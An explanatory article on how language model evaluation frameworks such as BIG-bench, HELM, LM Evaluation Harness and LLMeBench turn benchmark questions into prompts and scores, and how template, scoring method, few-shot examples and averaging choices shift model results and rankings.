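# Prompt handling in language model evaluation frameworks: BIG-bench, HELM, LM Evaluation Harness and LLMeBench compared

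## From a test question to a reported score

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. To find out what a model can do, researchers give it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, plus a metric, the rule that turns the model's replies into a number. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. ARC has grade-school science questions. The code that runs a benchmark is called an evaluation framework, or often a harness. It loads the questions, turns each one into text, sends it to the model, reads the reply and adds up the points.

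Four frameworks come up repeatedly in arguments about prompts, the texts that a model receives:

- EleutherAI, an open-source research group, released the LM Evaluation Harness in 2021 to run every model on the same inputs with the same code, a purpose it explains in *Evaluating LLMs*.
- Several hundred researchers jointly wrote BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that appeared in 2022.
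- Stanford University published HELM, short for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), in November of that year, together with results for 30 models.
- Dalvi, Hasanain and colleagues (2023), in *LLMeBench*, introduced the Qatar Computing Research Institute's framework of that name, which lets a user set up a new test in under 20 lines of code.

BIG-bench and HELM are both benchmarks and frameworks, because each has its own selection of questions and comes with code that other people can run on a new model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists HELM as both a harness and a benchmarking protocol. It lists BIG-bench as a protocol, while *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) calls it a framework. The LM Evaluation Harness is only a framework. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman,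 Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), its developers call it an "orchestration" library, meaning that it should run any benchmark on any model without dictating which benchmarks matter. It includes over 60 academic benchmarks, according to the EleutherAI *lm eval* package page. LLMeBench is also a framework, although it comes with ready-made recipes for 31 tasks.

The same benchmark can produce different scores in different frameworks. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, for which the literature reports MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8.

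### One question, step by step

Here is an invented question in the style of ARC, as it might sit in a data file:

```
question: What gives the surface of Mars its red color?
choices:  lava | iron oxide in the soil | red plants | heat from the Sun
answer:   B
```

The record contains no prompt. The framework makes one by pouring the fields into a template, a fixed text with slots. A common template has the word "Question:", a slot for the question, one line per option with a letter in front, and the word "Answer:" at the end. With the slots filled, the result is:

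```
Question: What gives the surface of Mars its red color?
 A. lava
 B. iron oxide in the soil
 C. red plants
 D. heat from the Sun
Answer:
```

Using "Question:" rather than "Q:" and "A." rather than "(A)" is a choice, and published evaluations differ on both points, according to *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI. The spaces before the answer letters are also deliberate. Models process text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. With the extra space, the B in the list is the same token as the B that should follow "Answer:".

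The framework then adds few-shot examples, a few solved questions placed before the test question in the same layout, and the model can pick up the task from the pattern. MMLU originally came with five fixed examples. For other benchmarks, the number and selection vary. Gu and colleagues picked their five by hand, partly to avoid a set in which four of the five answers are A. The prompt may also start with a general instruction.

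If the model is a chat model, the prompt is also wrapped in a chat template, which adds special markers to show where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. Developers train chat models on conversations that contain these markers, so a framework that leaves them out sends the model a kind of input it was not trained on. Dalvi and colleagues argue that this puts several models at a disadvantage, especially small ones.

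The framework then sends a request containing the finished text and some settings. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses an MMLU anatomy question as an example, with a temperature of 0 and a limit of one token. At temperature 0, the model takes its most probable next token rather than drawing one at random, and one token is enough for a letter.

If the model returns "B", the framework compares this with the answer in the record and scores the match as 1. If the model instead writes "That would be the iron oxide, so B", the framework first needs an extraction rule, typically a regular expression (a search pattern for text), to find the letter. A pattern that fits one model's phrasing can miss another's, and Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code and the raw outputs, outsiders can hardly tell a wrong answer from a right answer in an unexpected format.

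After the last question, the framework averages the points. Sadjoli and colleagues write the procedure as a formula, here condensed into one line:

$$S(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(y_i,\;M(P(x_i))\big)$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the i-th question, $y_i$ is its correct answer and $n$ is the number of questions. $P$ is the prompt template, including any instruction and few-shot examples, so $P(x_i)$ is the finished prompt. $M$ is the model and $M(P(x_i))$ is its answer. $J$ is the metric. In the simplest case it gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so $S(M)$ is the share of questions the model got right. Real software has parts that the formula doesn't show separately. The chat template is part of $P$, the temperature is part of $M$, and the extraction rule is best thought of as part of $J$.

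The model always receives $P(x_i)$, never $x_i$ alone. $S(M)$ therefore measures a model together with a prompt, and a new template can change the same model's score. Most frameworks deal with this by using one static prompt for every model, though Sadjoli and colleagues prefer to tune the prompt for each model.

A benchmark's average score also depends on whether it is taken over questions or over subjects. If a model gets 90% of 100 questions right in one subject and 50% of 900 in another, its score is 54% averaged over questions and 70% averaged over subjects. The official MMLU script averages over questions, but not every paper does, and Biderman and colleagues put the effect on MMLU at several percentage points.

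### Lettered, cloze and generative formats

The Mars prompt above uses the lettered format, which lists all the options and requires the model to answer with a letter. The cloze format doesn't list the options.

```
Question: What gives the surface of Mars its red color?
Answer:
```

The framework appends the text of each option in turn ("lava", then "iron oxide in the soil", and so on) and measures the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation.

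A generative version lets the model write freely and recovers the answer afterwards. The wording below is a loose adaptation of one of the built-in formats in LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats*:

```
Choose the best option for the question below. Finish your reply
with the words "The best answer is" and one letter.

Question: What gives the surface of Mars its red color?
 A. lava
 B. iron oxide in the soil
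 C. red plants
 D. heat from the Sun
```

All three formats address what Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. People can word the same correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple choice avoids this problem by limiting the possible answers to a set that a simple program can check.

The cloze format became common with GPT-3 in 2020. A model trained only to predict text has had little training in picking letters from a list, and GPT-3 got much better results when it completed the sentence instead. However, some questions stop making sense in this format, such as those with "None of the above" as an option, because the model cannot see the other options. The generative format is closest to how people use chat models, but it needs a model that follows instructions. A weak model may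 fail on the format even when it could otherwise answer the question correctly.

The names of these formats vary between projects. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* calls the lettered format "joint" and the cloze format "separate". For MMLU, older versions of the LM Evaluation Harness used a hybrid format, in which the prompt lists the lettered options but the framework scores the full text of each option instead of its letter.

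### Log-likelihood scoring and the length of answers

A framework can score a lettered prompt in two ways. It can have the model generate one token and check whether it is the right letter, as in the HELM walk-through. Or it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D and take the highest, which is log-likelihood scoring. The two methods can disagree. For example, a model that begins its reply with "The" gets no credit under a one-token limit, but comparing the four probabilities always yields a letter.

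For an option $a$ made up of the tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the log-likelihood is the sum

$$\log P(a\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(a_j\mid \text{prompt},a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

and the option with the highest sum counts as the model's answer. Logarithms of probabilities are negative or zero, so "highest" means closest to zero. When the options are single letters, one call to the model supplies all four numbers. Cloze options usually run to several tokens and can need one call each.

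Longer options are at a disadvantage here because each extra token adds another negative number. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

| Option | Tokens | Characters | Raw log-likelihood | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lava | 1 | 4 | **−4.0** | −4.00 | −1.00 |
| iron oxide in the soil | 5 | 22 | −6.0 | **−1.20** | **−0.27** |
| red plants | 2 | 10 | −9.0 | −4.50 | −0.90 |
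| heat from the Sun | 4 | 17 | −10.4 | −2.60 | −0.61 |

Without length normalization, the model's answer is lava, to which it assigns about seven times the probability of the correct option, iron oxide. With normalization by tokens or characters, its answer is iron oxide. The model, prompt and probabilities are the same in both cases, so the normalization alone determines whether this question adds a 1 or a 0 to the score.

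Another correction, called PMI (pointwise mutual information) normalization, measures how much the question raises each option's log probability. The framework takes the option's log probability after the question and subtracts its log probability after the bare word "Answer:". If "lava" scores −7.0 without the question and "iron oxide in the soil" scores −16.0 (these numbers are also invented), the question raises the first by 3.0 and the second by 10.0, so the framework chooses iron oxide.

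None of these scoring methods is best for every benchmark. Dividing by length removes a bias toward short answers, but it also helps long wrong answers made of predictable words. In the table, it moves "heat from the Sun" from last place to second. When Gu and colleagues tried the raw score and three corrections on 15 models, dividing by characters gave the best result for every model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sentence continuations, and PMI gave the best result for every model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Their standard therefore fixes a method for each benchmark. The LM Evaluation Harness can report the raw result as "acc" and a length-normalized one as "acc_norm", so if a paper gives only "accuracy" from a cloze test, readers can't tell which scoring method it used.

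### Comparability, and three features that bear on it

Two scores are comparable when the difference between them reflects the models rather than the testing method. Stating that model X scores Y on ARC-Challenge without describing the testing method does not meet that condition, and Gu and colleagues call such statements "generally uninterpretable".

Changing the framework can shift models' scores by different amounts, which can change their ranking. When *UniACE* (2026) moved tests of AI agents from their original frameworks into a shared one, some scores rose, others fell, and the order of the models changed.

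The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, gives a more detailed account of comparability in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US standards institute NIST opened for comment in January 2026. It says that outputs should always be scored the same way for all models, but its advice on the prompt and settings used to generate them depends on the purpose of the evaluation, because a model's results with a prompt that works badly for it are weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

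People disagree about how strictly a comparison must control the way each model is adapted to the task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* takes the stricter view that a meaningful comparison requires this control. It gives all models the same prompts, but concedes that some might do better with different ones.

Three features of a framework determine how much of this a user can control. Prompt templates fix $P$, and control over them depends on where the text is stored, who can edit it, and whether every model gets the same template. Automated variation either runs the same questions under several templates, which gives many versions of $P$, or keeps the template and alters the questions, for instance by adding typos. Request tooling is the code that sends the finished prompt to the model and collects the reply, and it covers retries, stored responses, batching and decoding settings.

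Sadjoli and colleagues describe BIG-bench and the LM Evaluation Harness as early designs without built-in templates. They say HELM lets users define and save templates, and LLMeBench creates prompt variations automatically. At least the description of the LM Evaluation Harness is now wrong because, according to its documentation, adding one line to a task's configuration file produces a complete lettered, cloze or generative template.

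## BIG-bench: each task carries its own prompt

BIG-bench can be described as having no built-in templates, because no template applies to all of its tasks. The researchers who contributed each task also wrote the text given to models. The prompts therefore come with the questions, and anyone who uses the questions elsewhere has to decide whether to use the prompts too.

### Data files and programs

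A BIG-bench task is either a program or a JSON file, which is plain text organized into named fields. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) counted 212 tasks, 170 of them JSON files.

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers JSON tasks in a repackaged form, with fields called "inputs", "targets" and "multiple_choice_targets". For a task called object counting, a record might look like this (the question is invented):

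```
inputs:   I have two violins, a cabbage and a flute.
          How many musical instruments do I have?
targets:  3
multiple_choice_targets:  (empty)
```

The "inputs" field here already contains running text, whereas the Mars record kept the question and the options separate for the framework to assemble. The task's file can also include an instruction that applies to all its questions. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* that BIG-bench has a preferred metric for each task.

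Some tasks need a program because a fixed list of questions and answers can't represent them. The 42 tasks that were not JSON files include twenty questions, taboo and a text navigation game. In these games, the model's next input depends on its previous output.

Researchers who reuse BIG-bench tend to remove its programmatic tasks first. Ye and colleagues gathered 56,143 BIG-bench results to test whether a model's score is predictable from earlier ones, and they removed every programmatic task first. Zhou and colleagues also removed these tasks.

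Prompt wording varies between contributors, but a task often has only one version. Each of the 29 BIG-bench tasks in *State of What Art?* (2024), a study of scoring with many prompts, came with a single instruction template, whereas LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, has three per task. Having one template makes it easy to compare two models on the same task, since both get the same text, but harder to compare one model's results on two tasks. If a model scores 60 on logic and 20 on counting, it may be bad at counting or the counting task may have a poor instruction, and there is no way to tell which from a single template.

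### Two calls to the model

BIG-bench's way of talking to a model spread further than its prompts did. *GLM-130B* is a bilingual language model from 2022, and its documentation page *Evaluate Your Own Tasks* lists two methods that its developers took over from BIG-bench:

- `generate_text()` takes a prompt and returns the text that the model writes.
- `cond_log_prob()` takes a prompt and some candidate answers and returns how probable the model finds each of them.

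Together these cover generative and log-likelihood scoring. *GLM-130B* (2022) describes their use on BIG-bench-lite, an official selection of 24 tasks. For tasks with answer options, the model's developers computed the probability of each option's full text and chose the highest. For the rest, they had the model generate text, always taking the most probable next token. They kept BIG-bench's original prompts and used its official code to produce the few-shot examples and calculate the final scores.

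A new model is easy to attach because the framework uses only these two calls and doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens, how many processors it runs on or how its developers trained it. GLM-130B is a fairly demanding case, since it can fill in a blank inside a text as well as continue one. Its developers used a special blank marker for the BIG-bench answers, which are usually short, and didn't have to change the tasks. The LM Evaluation Harness has a similarly narrow interface. According to its documentation, a new model needs three methods, two for log-likelihoods and one for generation.

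Evaluators who use a shared interface must still decide how to score, including whether to normalize the numbers from `cond_log_prob()` for length. The GLM-130B developers don't mention doing this.

In their own toolkit, they also departed from BIG-bench by recommending a separate folder for each version of a task's prompt, so that users can run several versions and compare the results.

### The tasks under other people's instructions

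Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could write better instructions than people do, so they needed tasks with a human instruction to compare against. From BIG-bench's 170 JSON tasks, they dropped those with several subtasks, fewer than 150 examples, no human baseline, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match, which left 57. They then went through these by hand and kept 21 whose questions all require the same thing and whose files contain a clear instruction for it.

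They rejected another 21 tasks because the questions differed too much or because there was no clear human instruction. Such a task may have no sentence that another project could copy as the BIG-bench prompt.

For the tasks they kept, they put the instruction into their own template and tested InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, without few-shot examples. The scores below are on BIG-bench's normalized scale, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the level of a human expert. Worse-than-chance performance gets a negative score.

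| Task | Human instruction | Automatically found instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 2.0 | 44.0 |
| Navigate (do these directions lead back to the start?) | −8.0 | 12.0 |
| Word sorting | 11.0 | 30.0 |
| Implicatures (does this reply mean yes or no?) | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Logical fallacy detection | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Ruin names (pick the funny misspelling) | 1.3 | −14.7 |

With the human instruction, InstructGPT scores 2.0 on object counting and looks almost unable to count. A different instruction moves it nearly halfway to a human expert's score. A table of BIG-bench results that showed only the first score would misrepresent the model. The automatic instructions did at least as well as the human ones on 17 of the 21 tasks, but they did worse on the other four and made no difference on implicatures. InstructGPT is also an old model, and gaps this large may be rarer in newer ones.

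### BIG-Bench Hard

Later projects mostly used a smaller selection called BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, which Suzgun and colleagues published in 2022. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) reports that Suzgun's team removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline or an unsuitable metric, and then every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. This left 23 tasks. Some projects count 27, because two tasks come in three sizes each.

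Zhou and colleagues list three of the 23 BBH tasks (Boolean expressions, multistep arithmetic and web of lies) among the BIG-bench tasks that were not JSON files. In BBH, each is a fixed set of 250 questions, so the tasks had changed form before anyone edited the template.

Suzgun and colleagues also wrote new prompts for BBH, with three chain-of-thought examples per task that spell out the reasoning before the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found logical errors in the examples for at least three tasks. One multistep arithmetic example multiplies −61 by −3 and gets 123, which is the right answer to the original problem but not to that multiplication. Suzgun and colleagues accepted the corrections, so "the official BBH prompts" can mean either the original or the corrected text.

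The errors may not have mattered much. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the examples with nonsense that still ended in the correct answer, and ran OpenAI's Codex model on all the tasks. Its average accuracy was close to its accuracy with valid reasoning, and higher than when it was asked for the answer alone. Apparently the examples helped mainly through something other than their logic, perhaps their layout or the habit of writing out steps. This was one model from several years ago, so newer models may behave differently.

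### One counting question in three templates

Object counting belongs to both BIG-bench and BBH, so it is possible to follow one question through several projects. Zhou and colleagues would present the invented question about violins like this:

```
Instruction: [the instruction for this task]
Input: I have two violins, a cabbage and a flute.
       How many musical instruments do I have?
Output:
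```

The evaluation framework EvalScope documents its default version on EvalScope's *BBH* page. With the long parts in brackets, it comes to this:

```
[description of the task]
[three solved questions with written-out reasoning]

Q: I have two violins, a cabbage and a flute.
   How many musical instruments do I have?
A: Let's think step by step. [request to give the result
   after the words "So the answer is"]
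```

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, use almost nothing but the question:

```
Question: I have two violins, a cabbage and a flute.
          How many musical instruments do I have?
Answer:
```

The rest of the method differs as well.

| | Zhou and colleagues | EvalScope | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
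| Solved examples | none | three, with reasoning | none |
| Request to reason | no | yes | no, but all six models are reasoning models |
| Checking a counting answer | exact match | accuracy, with the answer after a fixed phrase | GPT-5-nano judges whether the answer is equivalent |
| Result | normalized score | share correct | each reply marked correct or incorrect |

All three results would be called "object counting". But if a model replies "three", an exact match against "3" fails, while a judge model that checks for equivalence should accept the answer. The scales also differ. On a task with two options, random guessing scores about 50% on plain accuracy and about 0 on the normalized scale.

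Asking a model to reason can affect its results even more than the scoring does. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier result in which adding "Let's think step by step" raised InstructGPT's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase probably helps reasoning models much less, because they write out their steps without being told to. A comparison between an old score and a new one may therefore involve different kinds of models as well as different templates.

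The average BBH question has about 700 characters and EvalScope's average prompt has about 3,300, so examples and instructions make up roughly four-fifths of what the model reads. With the third template, the question is nearly all of the prompt.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues were testing ways to estimate whether a reasoning model's answer is right, not ranking models, so a bare template was a reasonable choice. They also discarded about 6.5% of the replies, mainly because they were empty or the model repeated itself in a loop. Across all their test sets, 50,792 replies from QwQ-32B remained, but only 44,409 from the much smaller Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning. Accuracy calculated from the remaining replies would leave out failures that another framework counts as wrong answers, and would leave out more of them for the weaker model.

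Settings can also differ within one framework. DeepEval, another evaluation library, lets users choose the number of few-shot examples for BBH and advises them that more examples can raise the overall score. Comparing two models' BBH scores from DeepEval therefore requires knowing how many examples each model was given. The set of tasks can vary too, since *State of What Art?* used only 15 of BBH's 23.

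### From Hard to Extra Hard

According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), the best models were scoring above 90% on BBH by early 2025, and developers were dropping it from their reports. At scores this high, a gap of two or three points between models could easily come from the prompt template. Some points were also easy to get, because eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and in the geometric shapes task the answer is "triangle" whenever the drawing instructions contain three line commands.

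Kazemi and colleagues, most of them at Google, replaced every BBH task with a harder one that tests similar skills. The new questions are about six times as long on average. In object counting, the model has to find the relevant items in a very long list full of distractors. The researchers kept revising each task until two of Google's Gemini models scored below 70% on it. They admit that this may make it unfair to compare those two models with others.

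At least some of the instructions are now in the questions. Each causal judgment question, for example, ends with instructions on when to reply "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous". Another project can still add examples or change the output limit, but it has to write less of the prompt itself.

The choice of average has a large effect on the published results. Kazemi and colleagues use an adjusted harmonic mean, which punishes a model for doing very badly on any task. With $a_k$ as the accuracy on task $k$ in percent, it is

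$$H=\frac{23}{\sum_{k=1}^{23}\frac{1}{a_k+1}}$$

where the added 1 prevents division by zero. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 9.8 on this measure, and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, scored 44.8. Averaged over questions instead, the best results in the two groups were 23.9% and 54.2%. These are scores for models of early 2025, nearly two years old now, and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

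The choice of average can reverse a ranking. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, has a mean accuracy of about 35% over the 23 tasks, against about 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its harmonic mean is lower, at 6.8 against 9.8. This is mainly because it got 0% on two tasks, which account for about 60% of the sum in the formula's denominator. Kazemi and colleagues checked the scores that fell below random guessing and found that in most cases the model had run past the length it could handle and its text had broken down, leaving no final answer to extract.

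## HELM: one specification for adapting every model

HELM separates the prompt from the task, whereas BIG-bench supplies them together. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* divides an evaluation into a scenario, an adaptation and a metric. A scenario is a set of questions with reference answers, some for use as solved examples and the rest for testing. Adaptation is everything needed to get a language model to answer those questions, from the wording of the prompt to the temperature.

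Developers can adapt a model to a benchmark by prompting it or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on questions from the benchmark. Before HELM, published results mixed the two methods. On HellaSwag, the score for Google's T5 came from fine-tuning and the score for GPT-3 from prompting, so the gap between them partly reflected how much help each model had received. HELM aimed to evaluate the language model itself rather than a system built around it for one benchmark, so it adapted all 30 models in the same way, with a prompt containing up to five solved examples.

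Before HELM, the average model had published scores on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, even counting results obtained under any conditions. HELM raised the average to 96.0%.

The specification is the same for every model but differs between scenarios. *Scenarios*, a catalogue from the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), the Stanford group behind HELM, documents many of the formats. It lists the labels "Passage:", "Question:" and "Answer:" for bAbI, a set of small reasoning puzzles, and an instruction in Tamil for a set of Tamil questions. As with BIG-bench, these differences make it hard to compare one model's scores on two scenarios.

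### The fields of the specification

The adapter specification is a list of settings. These are the main ones for TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions, and CNN/DailyMail, which has news articles to summarize:

| Field | What it controls | TruthfulQA | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | text at the top of the prompt | none | Summarize the given documents. |
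| Input prefix | label before each question or article | Question: | Document: |
| Output prefix | label before each answer | Answer: | Summary: { |
| Maximum training instances | number of few-shot examples | 5 | 5 |
| Temperature | randomness of the reply | 0 | 0.3 |
| Maximum tokens | longest permitted reply | 5 | 128 |
| Stop sequence | text that ends the reply | line break | } |
| Number of outputs | replies per prompt | 1 | 1 |

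Further fields set the text before each answer option and before each example. With the CNN/DailyMail settings, the prompt looks roughly like this:

```
Summarize the given documents.

Document: [first example article]
Summary: {[its summary]}

[up to four more examples]

Document: [test article]
Summary: {
```

HELM uses the braces to detect where the summary ends. Every example closes with a brace, so the model will probably close its own summary the same way, and HELM stops it there. For short answers, HELM stops at a line break instead. The token limit is usually only a backup because its effect, unlike that of a closing brace, depends on the tokenizer. A limit of 128 tokens allows more text for a model with long tokens than for one with short tokens.

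HELM picks the few-shot examples at random from the training questions, with one constraint. If the answers come from a fixed set, such as "positive" and "negative", it first takes an example of the most common answer, then one of the next most common, and so on. When five examples don't fit within the model's input limit, it uses fewer. T5 could read 512 tokens and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 could read 4,000, so they could see different numbers of examples under the same specification.

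HELM uses the same examples in the prompt for every test question in a run. The GPT-3 evaluation of 2020 instead drew new examples for each question, which averages out the effect of lucky and unlucky choices. HELM's developers considered fixed examples more realistic, since a person who has only five can't keep drawing new ones. But an unlucky set affects the whole score, so they ran each evaluation three times, with different examples each time.

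### From a command to a finished prompt

To test GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model, on ten anatomy questions from MMLU, a user types:

```
helm-run --run-entries mmlu:subject=anatomy,model=openai/gpt2
         --suite my-suite --max-eval-instances 10
```

The text after `--run-entries` is the run entry, and Stanford CRFM's *Run Entries* explains its parts. The word before the colon is the name of a function in HELM's code. This function returns a run specification, which contains the scenario, the adapter settings and the metrics. The argument `subject=anatomy` tells the function which questions to use, and `model=openai/gpt2` fills in the model. HELM then loads the questions, draws the examples and builds one prompt for each test question. In this one, the test question is invented:

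```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy.

Question: [first solved question]
A. [option]
B. [option]
C. [option]
D. [option]
Answer: C

[four more solved questions]

Question: Which organ pumps blood through the body?
A. Liver
B. Heart
C. Spleen
D. Pancreas
Answer:
```

The instruction, the labels and the five examples come from the `mmlu` function, not the run entry, so two people who use the same entry in the same version of HELM get the same template.

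Users can still change most of it. Adding `max_train_instances=0` to the entry removes the few-shot examples, and an `instructions=` argument selects another instruction. HELM calls these additions run expanders because each takes one run specification and can return several modified ones. The model argument is also a run expander, and `model=text` selects every text model HELM can find. For a new template, Stanford CRFM's *Adding New Scenarios* recommends copying the function of a similar task and editing it in a separate file, which leaves HELM's own code unchanged.

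"MMLU in HELM" can therefore mean five examples in the prompt or none, and a whole subject or ten questions. With ten questions, each answer is worth ten percentage points. The original paper used at most 1,000 questions per scenario, and with 1,000 questions a score of 70% has a margin of error of about three points either way. HELM's developers warn that some of the differences they report may not be statistically significant. The sample script in Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* also uses 1,000 questions, but only one set of few-shot examples, so its output can't show how much the score depends on that set.

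However, HELM makes such differences easy to trace. As Stanford CRFM's *Tutorial* describes, each run leaves a folder that includes these files:

- `run_spec.json` has the scenario, adapter settings and metrics.
- `scenario_state.json` has every request to the model and every response.
- `per_instance_stats.json` has the result for each question, and `stats.json` has the totals.

Anyone with this folder can read the exact prompts and apply a different extraction rule to the saved responses without rerunning the model.

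### Three ways to pose a multiple-choice question

HELM has three methods for multiple choice. The joint method uses the lettered format, as in the anatomy prompt, and the separate method uses the cloze format. The separate-calibrated method also uses the cloze format, but adds essentially the PMI normalization described earlier, which corrects for how probable each option is on its own. For a question with four options, the joint method needs one request, the separate method four, and the separate-calibrated method up to eight.

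If earlier work had established a method for a benchmark, the developers used it. Otherwise they preferred the joint method, unless the options were natural continuations of the text. The joint method is cheaper, can use few-shot examples, and lets the model compare the options. MMLU and TruthfulQA both use the joint method by default.

### The prompting analysis of 2022

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* also reports experiments on the prompts themselves. These are now dated, because most of the models had not been trained to follow instructions and the developers left the commercial models out of several experiments to save money.

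HELM tested maximums of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, using as many as fitted. Going from none to one helped every model, including some that had scored 0% without an example. The exception was CNN/DailyMail, where almost all models summarized better with no example, perhaps because the reference summaries were poor. Adding more than one example did not help consistently across models and scenarios. OPT, an open model from Meta with 175 billion parameters, benefited most consistently, improving with every increase on three scenarios.

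The choice of examples usually mattered little. The developers calculated the gap between each model's best and worst scores over the three sets of examples. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap across scenarios was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on NaturalQuestions with a Wikipedia passage in the prompt, the median gap across models was 0.173. GPT-3's largest version had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 with the three sets. F1 measures the overlap in words between the reply and the reference answer.

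Wording could affect scores even more. The developers tried a few changes to the instructions and labels, which they describe as fairly arbitrary. With one variant, Anthropic-LM, an early Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, reached 67.3% on the same NaturalQuestions test, while the multilingual model BLOOM fell from around 60% to 8.5%. The developers suspect that some variants interacted badly with particular tokenizers.

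The multiple-choice method produced the most awkward results for a framework that treats all models alike. These are accuracies in percent:

| Benchmark and model | Separate | Separate-calibrated | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, OPT | 79.1 | 54.8 | 30.2 |
| OpenBookQA, OPT | 44.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| OpenBookQA, Anthropic-LM | 44.4 | 55.8 | 69.6 |

On OpenBookQA, the two models are nearly tied with the separate method, and OPT leads by 2.8 points with calibration. With the joint method, Anthropic-LM leads by almost 39 points. If each model gets its best method, Anthropic-LM leads by 11 points. The first three comparisons use the same method for both models, but they support different conclusions about which model is better.

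The HellaSwag row overstates the effect of the format alone, because the separate prompt had no few-shot examples and the joint prompt had five. Still, the methods ranked in the same order on HellaSwag for all six models in this experiment, which makes sense for a benchmark about continuing a text.

On OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, five of the six models generally did best with calibration and worst with the joint method, which was HELM's default for MMLU. The sixth, Anthropic-LM, did best with the joint method. The joint method is probably a better default today than it was then, because current chat models have had far more training in following instructions and in that respect resemble Anthropic-LM more than OPT.

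### Whether the same prompt is a fair prompt

One objection to these results is that a uniform prompt can favor some models. For example, the BigScience project designed T0++ to work without few-shot examples, but HELM tested it with five. T5 was not designed to learn from examples or follow instructions in a prompt, but HELM's test required both.

HELM's developers concede the point and have two answers. First, they regard a prompt as something a user types. Users write plain requests and shouldn't need "model-specific incantations" to get good results. If a model works only with special wording, users learn something true about it from a low score with ordinary wording. Second, the developers hoped that simple, generic prompts would push companies to build models that can replace one another without users rewriting the prompt.

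The second answer is a recommendation that companies declare how others should evaluate their models. Evaluators would then have fewer arbitrary choices to make, although a company could declare conditions that flatter its model.

The first answer is convincing for wording but much less so for the multiple-choice method, because no user compares the log probabilities of four continuations. The evaluator chooses that method, and results on OpenBookQA show that the choice can decide how models rank. HELM's developers acknowledge that this result raises basic questions about when uniform treatment is fair, and they leave these questions to later work. Other researchers have since run HELM with a prompt optimized separately for each model.

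### Typos, names and dialects

HELM can also alter the test questions automatically. For its robustness metric, it converts a question to lowercase, contracts phrases such as "it is", swaps some words for common misspellings and adds random spaces. An invented example:

```
Original:   Which planet is the largest? It is not Earth.
Perturbed:  which  planet is teh   largest?  it's not  earth.
```

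To measure fairness, HELM changes the dialect of the text or the people it mentions. "My grandfather baked the bread" might become "My grandmother baked the bread". If the reference answer is "grandfather", HELM changes that too. It can also swap first names or surnames associated with different groups, or replace Standard American English words with African American English equivalents. The developers admit that word swaps are a crude imitation of a dialect.

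A model gets credit for a question only if it answers every version correctly. With $T_j(x_i)$ as the j-th version of question $x_i$, and the other symbols as in the formula for $S(M)$, the robustness score is

$$R(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j J\big(y_i,\;M(P(T_j(x_i)))\big)$$

The original question counts as one of the versions, so robustness can't be higher than accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in their original form and 78 with typos, but only 72 in both forms. Its accuracy is 80% and its robustness is 72%.

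This is input perturbation, not prompt variation, because the template $P$ is the same in every term of the formula and only the question inside it changes. Prompt variation would keep $x_i$ and replace $P$ with $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on. According to Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure*, which now carries a warning about its age, the software changes the questions before the adapter receives them. The page's sample configuration alters only the test questions, so the few-shot examples remain free of typos.

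A high robustness score therefore doesn't mean that a model would do equally well with another instruction or other labels. The score reflects changes to the input, which can also have a large effect. On NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA dropped from 72.6% to 38.9% with the robustness perturbations. On HellaSwag, Cohere's largest model led that model by 1.2 points on the original questions but trailed it, 66% to 67.8%, with the fairness perturbations.

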